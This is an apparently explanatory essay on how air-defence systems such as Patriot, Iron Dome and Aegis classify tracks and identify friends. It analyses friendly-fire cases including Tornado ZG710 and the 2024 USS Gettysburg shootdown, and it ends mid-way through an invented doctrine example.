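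Looser criteria also recognise more real missiles. Suppose they recognise 99% instead of 95%. If the enemy fires nine missiles in those 30 days, the battery will recognise 0.36 more of them on average and have 2.7 more false matches. If the enemy fires 900, it will recognise 36 more, with the same number of false matches. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off generally depends on the enemy's rate of fire.

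In Iraq in 2003 that rate was very low. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of coalition sorties to ballistic missile engagements at 4,000 to 1, although its own figures of 41,000 sorties and nine engagements give about 4,600 to 1. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot units held fire against six more Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land. Counting those six lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1, so the rate is still very low.

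The next table assumes that the criteria recognise all nine missiles and shows how far a crew could then trust a match.

| Chance that a friendly sortie meets the criteria | False matches in 41,000 sorties | Share of matches that are real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |

In the last row, the criteria wrongly match only one in every 1,000 friendly flights, yet four out of five alarms are false. This is known as the base-rate problem. When attackers are very rare, even a small error rate among friendly flights can produce most of the alarms.

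US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, which accounted for 18% of their 11 engagements (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Two in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, but the true error rate of the criteria must have been higher, because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery and this figure counts only the mistakes that ended in a shot.

The base rate for anti-radiation missiles was probably even lower. Aircraft normally launch these weapons, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. A US F-16 did hit a Patriot battery with a radar-homing missile after the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft. If the enemy fires no anti-radiation missiles, every match with those criteria is false, however good the criteria are.

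### Tornado ZG710

The Royal Air Force lost an aircraft to such a match. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Patriot missile hit it, instantly killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. The fullest public account is the summary of the RAF inquiry in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

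The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on the screen showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado's pilot had just begun to descend. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he started down rapidly from 23,000 feet, and the Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the aircraft was then 25 km from the battery.

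An aircraft descending towards an airfield near a radar loosely resembles a missile diving at the radar. A missile flying straight at the battery from a height of 17,938 feet (5.5 km) and 25 km away would have to descend at about 12.5°. An aircraft descending from the same point at 5°, a figure chosen for illustration, would pass over the battery at a height of 3.3 km. A strict test could separate the two, but missiles do not all fly in straight lines, and more aircraft will meet a test that allows for many kinds of dive.

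Patriot's programmers based its criteria for anti-radiation missiles on those available anywhere in the world. The board found the criteria very broad, and concluded that they "should have been much tauter" and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) suggests that they were broad because the Army sends Patriot units all over the world, where they may face many different missiles. With a single set of criteria, units don't each have to retune their software, and they have some protection if intelligence about the local enemy is wrong. But broad criteria also put friendly pilots at risk. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's criteria.

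The missing IFF reply left the battery without evidence that the aircraft was friendly and contributed to the computer classifying it as a missile. The board found that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The tests of class and identity were not fully separate protections, because one broken transponder weakened both.

By misclassifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the computer also allowed the battery to engage it on its own authority. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The rules of engagement added no further check strong enough to protect a misclassified aircraft.

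The crew also had few ways to check for themselves. Their battery was operating autonomously, in the Patriot sense, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. They could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a fuller picture of air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder.

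The crew, not the computer, decided to fire. The board says they had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports slightly less, with up to 50 tracks to monitor, and Hawley puts the time at under 10 seconds. The longer figure may cover the whole period in which a shot was possible and the shorter one the time the crew felt they had, but neither source explains its figure. The difference matters because the board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, as the Tornado's path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it gave little attention to recognising false alarms.

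Accounts of the Tornado's route also conflict. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the aircraft had missed the zone set aside for returning friendly aircraft. The RAF board, which reported later and had the data recorder, found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights. The board criticised the planners for writing the return procedure without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries.

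*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules. The British board also named the transponder, but as one of eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, singled out the transponder, the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement. The British account is more useful for designing an envelope because transponders will sometimes fail, and tighter criteria would have protected any aircraft whose transponder had failed.

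### What earlier tests had shown

Patriot received software to counter anti-radiation missiles as part of an upgrade that the Army tested in May and June 1996. Units had it by 1998, according to *Patriot PAC-3 Missile System*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). Earlier tests had already suggested a danger to friendly aircraft. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. It adds that Patriot units firing simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and once would have shot down four F-16s flying together. The US military's Joint Forces Command confirmed the last two exercises to Boese.

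It is unclear from these reports whether the computer mistook aircraft for missiles or correctly classed them as aircraft but misidentified which side they belonged to. Hawley, whose team had read the documents of the official inquiries, is more specific. He writes that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, that later software did not fully fix the problem, and that crew training did not include the warnings. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

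The exercises were a stronger warning than their small number of incidents suggests. If Patriot engaged only 1 friendly flight in 20,000, a hypothetical exercise with 500 flights would have about a 2.5% chance of producing an incident. Several exercises in a row produced them, so either the error rate was much higher than 1 in 20,000 or the exercises were much harder for Patriot than war, perhaps because some friendly aircraft were playing the enemy.

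More warnings came shortly before and during the invasion. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that a Patriot unit in Jordan had similar trouble in the preceding months, but nobody alerted other crews or coalition pilots. Robert Riggs, a reporter with a Patriot unit in Iraq, told CBS News that screens showed incoming ballistic missiles where there was nothing, or where there was a US aircraft. He once saw a technician from the manufacturer run into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. An Army report confirmed that batteries in various places were detecting non-existent missiles. The computers usually corrected these errors themselves, so a crew that waited would often have seen the threat disappear. On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was shot down, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

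Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing office until 2001, told the Los Angeles Times that a system unable to tell a plane from a missile needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. Commanders can impose such rules faster than programmers can rewrite the criteria. Evidence on the criteria remained limited for years. In 2014, DOT&E's report *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* still recommended a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check the models and simulations.

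### Iron Dome and the machine guns

Late on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets from Gaza, where Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise but nobody had launched a rocket. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, counts 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, counts about 20. At about $50,000 each, the interceptors cost between $500,000 and $1 million in total.

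Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, blamed "over-sensitivity" for triggering Iron Dome but denied any human or technical error. Ahronheim reports that the military had made the system more sensitive because Palestinians planned demonstrations in Gaza over the following weeks. The radar then detected something flying towards the Israeli community of Zikim on what looked like a ballistic path. Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, adds that the range was five kilometres and that the crew had five seconds to decide. Haimovich said he had not cared at the time whether the object was a mortar shell, a rocket or machine-gun fire.

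His explanation is plausible. After burnout, a rocket falls along an arc, as a bullet does. They differ in size and in how quickly the air slows them, but measuring those differences takes time. If a commander also lowers the amount of evidence required, some bullets will meet the criteria. The criteria worked as set, so the decision to change the setting was what needed examining.

Something similar had happened in November 2015, when gunfire inside Gaza led an Iron Dome battery to launch one interceptor after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015).

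Haimovich defended the trade-off to reporters, saying that in quiet periods he would intercept threats he would let pass in an emergency, and that he was not afraid of running out of interceptors. When interceptors are plentiful and rockets are few, a wasted shot costs mainly money, while a missed rocket may kill someone. The balance was reversed for Patriot crews in 2003, because a false match could kill a friendly pilot. Even so, during Iron Dome's false alarm, sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, and Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions afterwards. Gross notes that repeated false alarms may also teach residents to ignore the sirens.

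### Slow drones and the speed threshold

Attack drones also make the criteria harder to set. A minimum speed is one of the easiest ways to keep birds, road traffic and light aircraft off the computer's list of threats. But a propeller-driven drone such as the Shahed-136 flies at around 50 m/s, slower than many helicopters, so a minimum of 100 m/s would exclude it too. Designers who want the system to engage the drone have to lower the minimum speed and, because the drone can fly low, include low tracks as well.

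Suppose that lowering the minimum speed from 100 m/s to 40 m/s adds 300 helicopter and light-aircraft flights a day to the tracks that the computer tests. Flying low and slowly towards a base is normal for a helicopter, so suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of these flights meets the new criteria. The change would add a false match every three or four days, whereas the strict criteria in the earlier example produced one in 100 days from 1,000 flights. Designers can remove some of the added false matches by also testing for the size of the echo or the flicker from a helicopter's rotor, but each test will also reject some drones.

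A slow target leaves the crew more time. By the horizon formula, a radar 15 m above the sea has a line of sight to a drone at a height of 100 m from about 57 km, and the drone needs 19 minutes to cover that distance. Its echo may be too weak to detect at that range, and on land hills may hide it. But even if the radar first detects it at 5 km, the crew has 100 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a subsonic sea-skimming missile detected at the horizon. Against a single drone, a commander can therefore lower the speed threshold and keep the system in semi-automatic mode, but dozens of drones arriving together would use up that time.

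## Identifying friends: transponders, data links and what silence means

When a returning fighter's position and motion both fit an attack, only identifying it as a friend can keep the defence from engaging it. Radar echoes do not show who owns an aircraft, so the defence has to get that information from the aircraft itself, either by querying it over the radio (identification friend or foe, or IFF) or by receiving position reports that it sends unprompted. Both methods need working equipment at both ends. An object that sends no answer may be hostile, neutral, or a friend with faulty equipment.

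### How an IFF exchange works

The defence has an interrogator, usually next to its radar, and the aircraft has a transponder. One exchange takes about a thousandth of a second or less:

1. The interrogator points its beam towards a track and transmits a challenge, a short pattern of pulses at 1,030 MHz.
2. Every transponder in the beam receives the challenge and recognises from the pattern what kind of answer it calls for.
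3. The transponder replies at 1,090 MHz. In the encrypted modes, it first uses a secret key to check that the challenge is genuine and to work out the right answer.
4. The interrogator decodes the reply, checks it and measures how long it took.
5. The computer looks for a track at the place the reply came from and attaches the reply to it.

The timing gives the distance. If a reply arrives a time t after the challenge, and the transponder needs a time t₀ to respond, the aircraft is at a distance of

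r = c(t − t₀)/2,

where c is the speed of light. A civil transponder takes 3 microseconds to respond, so a reply that arrives after 203 microseconds comes from 30 km away.

A valid reply can still be assigned to the wrong track in the last step. A beam 3° wide is about 3 km across at a distance of 60 km. If a friend and a stranger are both inside it at nearly the same distance, the computer may attach the friend's reply to the stranger's track, so that the stranger appears friendly and the friend appears not to have replied.

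### Military modes and civil codes

Engineers call the different kinds of question modes. The main ones are these:

| Mode | What the reply contains | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Short military codes for a mission, unit or aircraft | No |
| 3/A | A four-digit code that a traffic controller assigns | No |
| C | The aircraft's height | No |
| S | A permanent address for that aircraft, often with its height and flight number | No |
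| 4 | Pulses whose timing proves that the aircraft holds the current key | Yes |
| 5 | A stronger proof of the same kind, which can include identity and position | Yes |

Airliners and military aircraft share modes 3/A, C and S so that air traffic controllers can handle both. A mode 3/A code has four digits from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes, and anyone with a civil transponder can set any of them. A civil code therefore suggests that an aircraft is an airliner but doesn't prove it. Sending one doesn't guarantee the aircraft's safety either. Iran Air 655 was sending a civil code when a US cruiser shot it down in 1988.

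In Mode 4, the correct reply depends on both the challenge and the key. If a transponder can delay its reply by any of 16 intervals and only one is correct, an enemy who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of answering one challenge correctly, but only a 1 in 65,536 chance of answering four in a row. A run of valid replies is therefore very strong evidence of a friend.

An enemy can record a genuine Mode 4 challenge, transmit it again later, and use the replies to locate aircraft, which gives friendly pilots a reason to switch Mode 4 off. Mode 5 ties each challenge to the time of day, so a recording soon stops working. It also spreads the signal over a wider band, which makes it harder to detect or jam. But both ends need accurate clocks as well as matching keys, so a working transponder will not reply if its crew has loaded yesterday's key or its clock has drifted too far.

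### Position reports over Link 16

Link 16 is an encrypted radio network that lets US and allied ships, aircraft and ground units exchange data automatically. Each aircraft on it regularly sends a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message, which gives its position, identity and some status details. A ship's computer compares the reported position with its radar tracks and labels the matching track as a friend.

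The match depends on fresh reports. A jet at 150 m/s covers 1.8 km in 12 seconds, so the computer has to project an old report forward, and the predicted position will be wrong if the jet has turned. If another track is nearer to that position, the computer may label that track friendly instead.

If the ship's own data link terminal fails, every friend disappears from the list at once, whereas a failure on one aircraft removes only that aircraft. An alert crew can find the fault by checking whether an aircraft they already know to be friendly is still reporting. The same check works for IFF.

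### What a reply permits and what silence permits

An envelope can forbid firing at a track that gives a valid friendly reply (the reply rule). It can also count a missing reply towards treating the track as hostile (the silence rule).

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that an Aegis cruiser's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before firing and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. But he says that when a carrier's escorts are under attack, their orders are to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly".

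The reply rule is safe to apply without much thought because an enemy can hardly ever produce a valid reply, so the rule spares almost no real targets. If the equipment fails, the rule does not protect the friend, which then has to rely on the rest of the envelope.

Treating silence as a sign of hostility turns an equipment fault into evidence against the aircraft. Commanders still have a good reason to do it, because an anti-ship missile carries no transponder and transmits nothing to identify itself as hostile, so a crew that waited for positive proof might be hit first. Silence is useful evidence as long as nearly all friendly aircraft reply when interrogated.

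How much repeating a challenge helps depends on why friends sometimes fail to answer. If a friend fails to answer 2% of challenges, perhaps because a wing blocks the antenna, and the failures are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But if the interrogator is broken, the chance is 100%, no matter how many times it repeats the challenge.

A crew seldom knows for certain which case applies. The next table is based on a hypothetical campaign in which 1,000 friendly aircraft and one missile approach the ship. The crew challenges each of them three times, and the missile never replies.

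| State of the equipment | Friends that miss all three challenges | Chance that a silent track is the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working, with independent misses of 2% | 0.008 | 99% |
| The same, but out of order for 1% of the aircraft | 10 | 9% |
| Interrogator broken throughout | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A fault that affects only one aircraft in a hundred lowers the figure from 99% to 9%. More challenges hardly help, because they remove only accidental misses, and three challenges have already removed nearly all of those. Checking whether the interrogator works would help the crew more.

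### Combining evidence

Evidence from elsewhere can compensate for a missing reply. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) network shares raw measurements from the sensors of many ships and aircraft, so that every ship builds the same tracks. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), a paper by staff of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped develop CEC, the network treats IFF replies as measurements too. A reply that one ship misses can still reach the shared track through another ship.

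If two ships' interrogators are each out of action 5% of the time, independently, both will be out at once only 0.25% of the time. But neither will get a reply from an aircraft whose transponder is broken.

The ships must also agree on what the evidence means. An operator on the unit that controls the network enters a set of identification rules, and every ship applies them. The rules can combine IFF replies and codes with an object's speed and its position relative to borders and airways. A hypothetical set might read:

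- if the track has given a valid encrypted reply, label it a friend;
- otherwise, if it is inside an airway, sends a civil code and flies at an airliner's speed, label it neutral;
- otherwise, if it has crossed the enemy's border and is flying fast towards the fleet, label it suspect;
- otherwise, label it unknown.

The order of the rules matters. If the rule on borders came first, the computer would label a friendly jet returning from a raid as a suspect before checking its transponder reply. Common rules prevent two ships from giving the same aircraft different labels, but a badly written rule then produces the same wrong label on every ship.

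Patriot combines evidence by adding it up. The U.S. Army's public manuals describe a scoring process that takes in a track's replies, its use of corridors and its behaviour. Here is how such a score might work, with invented weights:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid encrypted reply | +100 |
| Inside a return corridor at the right height and speed | +40 |
| No encrypted reply | −20 |
| Came from enemy territory | −30 |

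Suppose a track counts as a friend if it scores +30 or more, hostile if it scores −50 or less, and unknown if it scores anything in between. A jet returning from a raid along the corridor with a working transponder scores 100 + 40 − 30 = +110 and counts as a friend. If its transponder has failed, it scores 40 − 20 − 30 = −10 and counts as unknown. If it has also strayed just outside the corridor, it loses the 40 points, falls to −50 and counts as hostile.

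The jet in the last case has done nothing hostile. A piece of its equipment has failed, it has made a small navigational error, and it came from enemy territory because its commanders sent it there. Without the penalty for silence, it would score −30 and stay unknown, and a battery that may engage only hostile tracks would not fire on it.

Scores can also be misleading when several pieces of evidence have a common cause. An electrical fault might disable both the transponder and the navigation equipment that keeps the jet in its corridor. The computer would then deduct points for the missing reply and withhold points for staying in the corridor, counting one fault as two separate reasons for suspicion.

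### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Most of these failures occurred together in the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18F fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, shooting down one and nearly hitting the other. All four crew members survived. The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later, which U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarized in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

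Gettysburg's crew directed air and missile defence for the carrier's group of ships but knew little about the group's plans. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's study of the redacted report, adds that the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing for that day's air strike on the Houthis in Yemen. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters should hand targets over to ships.

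The Houthis responded to the strike with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. Marine Corps Times reports that commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. As aircraft landed on the carrier during the night, observers aboard Gettysburg came to believe that all of them were back. Several were still flying, including the two F/A-18Fs, which had been refuelling other aircraft. The mistaken belief made silence much more dangerous, because a crew that thinks no friendly aircraft are flying has no innocent explanation for a track that doesn't answer.

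#### The faults

Link 16 had worked badly on Gettysburg for weeks, and that evening it failed from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC. The shots came more than two hours after it returned, so this outage cannot explain them by itself. But the investigators also found a problem with the ship's Link 16 position reports at the time of the decision to fire. Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on the link at all, but the investigators' finding suggests that the ship's equipment was at least partly at fault, and according to Shukla's timeline the strike aircraft took off with working links.

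IFF was less reliable still. Members of the crew described several intermittent faults to the investigators, which TWZ quotes from the report:

- the display showed old replies;
- Mode 5 replies did not appear on it;
- replies failed to match up with the tracks from CEC;
- the system produced "spiral tracks".

Shukla found an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the ship's log for the week before. In the last five hours, the crew had reset the system after five failures without reporting them to the group's commanders, whose standing orders required working IFF. The length of each failure is not public, but assuming ten minutes each, IFF was down for 50 of those 300 minutes. Challenges to a friend would then have failed one time in six, and a second or third attempt a few seconds later would usually have failed as well because the system was still down.

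The people on watch did not know about the malfunction, although others on the ship knew of it well. The Washington Times (2025) explains that the watch in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, changed while the jets were returning. The new operators saw the jets as unknown contacts and had no reason to doubt the system that had failed to label them. They thought their situation matched the first row of the earlier table, but it was much closer to the last.

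Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage because its helicopter was landing, and restored it only shortly before the shots. Eyer's explanation of why this mattered is plausible. According to the people he spoke to, at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the reduction. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody identified it as an incoming missile. A friendly label belongs to a track, so when the computer starts a new track for the same aircraft, it has to identify the aircraft again.

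CEC exists partly to bridge such gaps, because other ships' measurements can maintain a track when one ship's radar cannot. Eyer believes that CEC was down on Gettysburg and would have prevented the shooting if it had worked. The reported failure to match IFF replies with CEC tracks makes it doubtful that CEC would have prevented the shooting, because a shared track protects a friend only if the reply is attached to it. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

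Eyer also says that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the same part of the ship's Aegis software: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar signals. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on informants he did not name. The official findings on IFF and position reports support him on two of the three. If he is right, the ship had much less backup than it seemed to. Three independent channels that each fail 5% of the time will all fail together once in 8,000 times, but if they pass through one faulty program, they may fail together once in 20.

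This would also explain why the reply rule did not save the aircraft, since the rule can prevent a launch only if the reply reaches the launch system.

#### The shots

In Shukla's timeline, Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 UTC. Its crew fired the first missile at 23:24, calling the shot self-defence, and the second about 40 seconds later. Marine Corps Times puts both launches a minute or so later, at 23:25 to 23:26. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

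The crew of the first jet saw the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second jet was about five nautical miles behind. Its crew switched on the afterburners and manoeuvred, and the missile's motor burned out before it reached them. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and exploded in the water. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

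The jets' movements should have raised doubts. The first jet was flying at 300 knots (about 154 m/s) and descending through 2,000 feet (610 m) towards the carrier. A subsonic sea-skimming missile flies nearly twice as fast and would be far lower at close range. The ship's exact threat criteria are not public, but a strict speed test would have excluded an aircraft this slow. The first jet had also checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

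Accounts of the redacted report do not establish whether Aegis was applying any automatic doctrine that night, meaning stored rules that label tracks or engage them without a further order. A fully automatic engagement is unlikely, because Shukla names the captain and two of his officers as taking part in the decision, and the investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire. A stored rule could still have labelled the jets or recommended the shots.

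Other people could have tried to stop the second missile. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and an officer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had called a missile. But the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The launches were only about 40 seconds apart, so even an order after one minute would have come too late to prevent the second. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators nevertheless thought the admiral commanding the group should have intervened before the second launch.

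#### Equipment or crew?

The Navy's public summary attributes the shooting to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The full investigation counted the faulty equipment among the circumstances but still found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigation also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's systems.

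That criticism is fair but incomplete. The investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots, and the speed of the first jet supports that finding. But the new watch could hardly have discounted a system they believed was working. The most useful precaution would have been to tell them that IFF was unreliable and that they should stop treating silence as a sign of an enemy until it was repaired. Shukla similarly argues that known faults in IFF and data links called for tighter procedural control, which nobody imposed. The Navy found the same IFF fault across its fleet and began repairing the software.

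### A silent drone and a missed one

Ten months before the Gettysburg shooting, on 27 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen made a similar mistake. Newly arrived in the Red Sea, it fired two missiles at a US MQ-9 drone. This aircraft was silent for a different reason, as it was reportedly flying without its transponder on (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). Both missiles missed, which Business Insider attributes to a malfunction in the ship's radar system.

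The Hessen's crew had not relied on IFF alone. They first asked nearby allies about the drone, as a careful crew should when a track is silent, but this could help only if the question reached someone who knew about the flight. An ally's reply that the drone is not theirs rules out only that ally's aircraft. A crew that takes the reply as proof of an enemy is again treating the lack of a friendly identification as hostile. The European Union, which ran the Hessen's mission, and the United States afterwards began to review how they kept their operations apart.

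A Kuwaiti fighter reportedly shot down the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, so the losses did not test an automated defence. However, Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes them to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

The opposite error is to take an enemy for a friend. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. US officials at first suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time. If so, they had relied on an expected arrival instead of a reply to a challenge, and requiring every returning drone to answer one could have exposed the attacker. According to later reports of an early military review, however, the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. In that case the base had no track to identify, and no identification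 rule would have helped.

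## Aegis doctrine statements: rules written by the ship's captain

Aegis crews write many of their own rules for labelling and engaging tracks. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. Each one specifies what the ship's Command and Decision computer, which directs the radar and the weapons, does with any track that meets certain conditions. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, had to rely on criteria that programmers had written years earlier.

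Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes in detail how crews use doctrine. Scharre, a former soldier who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

### How a statement acts on a track

A doctrine statement tells the computer to take an action when a track meets all of a set of conditions. The conditions apply to what the computer has recorded about the track, such as its range, height, speed and identity. Crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust how a ship's combat system reacts to threats, according to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals.

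Firing is only one possible action. USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988, had several statements in its computer that did other things. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists rules to:

- challenge every air and surface track more than 5 nautical miles away over IFF once a minute, out to a limit that censors removed;
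- relabel an unknown air track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots;
- alert an operator to any inbound air track 15 to 30 nautical miles away.

A doctrine statement that changes a track's identity can affect a shot without ordering one, because a weapons statement may have identity among its conditions. If a crew writes the identity statement too broadly, more tracks will meet the conditions of the weapons statement, even though that statement hasn't changed.

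### The four settings

A weapons statement also specifies how much of the engagement the computer carries out. Scharre describes four settings, of which the first needs no doctrine at all:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a human must do before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Choose the target, work through the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the engagement | Complete it, decide and fire |
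| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a deliberate action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the engagement and fires | Nothing further, once the statement is active and the firing key is on |

Despite its name, Auto SM is a semi-automatic setting. Only Auto-Special is automatic.

Galluch's sailors demonstrated all four modes in a simulator. The manual engagement took well under a minute from the first order to the launch, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds, by Scharre's count. The crew knew that a target was coming and had nothing else to do, so these times are probably close to the best possible.

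Galluch considers manual control good enough against one or two missiles. He worries that a watch of ten or twelve people might miss one if cruise missiles arrive from several directions while they are also controlling fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter.

Each doctrine statement has its own setting. One can apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which leave less time for a decision. The same ship can therefore be semi-automatic towards one track and automatic towards the next. This addresses Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, but an operator has to know which statement a track meets to know whether the computer will fire.

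### From the review board to the captain's order

Work on a ship's statements begins months before the ship sails. A doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the ship's expected missions, the available intelligence and the region. It recommends statements to the captain, who decides whether to approve them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may have different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese missiles differ from Iranian ones.

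This tailoring could prevent the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003, when Patriot's criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq. But fewer people examine one ship's rules than would examine fleet-wide rules, and other crews may not learn from one ship's mistake.

The board groups the statements into packages. A non-saturation package is for times when the crew can examine each possible threat carefully. A saturation package is for an attack too large for the crew to keep up with, and Galluch would arrange his so that one button activates all of it. He sees a place for Auto-Special in this package. Activating statements that the crew has already built and tested takes seconds.

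When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew inhibits the weapons, activates the statements and watches whether anything in the local traffic would have set off a launch. A test like this finds common mistakes much more easily than rare ones. If false matches occur at random at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of seeing none in T weeks is

P = e^(−λT),

which falls to 5% when λT reaches 3. One quiet week therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only an average of more than three false matches a week. To rule out more than one every ten weeks, the crew would need 30 quiet weeks, which is longer than many deployments. And the test covers only the traffic that happens to pass. It will reveal a statement that matches the daily airliner, but probably not one that matches a friendly fighter with a broken transponder.

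Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, but the captain can delegate this power in written orders to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors during a watch. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training slide, lists how much latitude to give this officer in releasing weapons as something for captains to consider. An officer with delegated power can activate a statement while the captain is asleep, so its wording has to make sense to someone who may not have been at the board's meetings.

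Scharre sees a difference of philosophy between Aegis, whose doctrine captures the captain's intentions, and Patriot, whose software captured those of its designers and testers. He also points to a difference in experience. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three Aegis ships, before he commanded one, while the officer who made the decision in Patriot's first friendly-fire shooting of 2003 was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training. The contrast is real, but a doctrine statement captures what the captain intended when the board wrote it, perhaps half a year before the attack, so the captain still has to notice when circumstances have changed.

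### Two statements and four tracks

The details of real weapons statements are secret, but an invented one shows how they work. This one is for sea-skimming missiles:

```
STATEMENT 1 (all values invented)
IF    range < 25 km
AND   height < 50 m
AND   speed > 200 m/s
AND   closest point of approach < 2 km
AND   identity is not "friend"
THEN  engage in Auto-Special
```

Suppose four tracks are heading for the ship. All of them will pass within 2 km of it, and none has the label "friend". The crew then adds a second statement, because the first does not cover slow drones:

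```
STATEMENT 2 (all values invented)
IF    range < 15 km
AND   height < 500 m
AND   speed > 30 m/s
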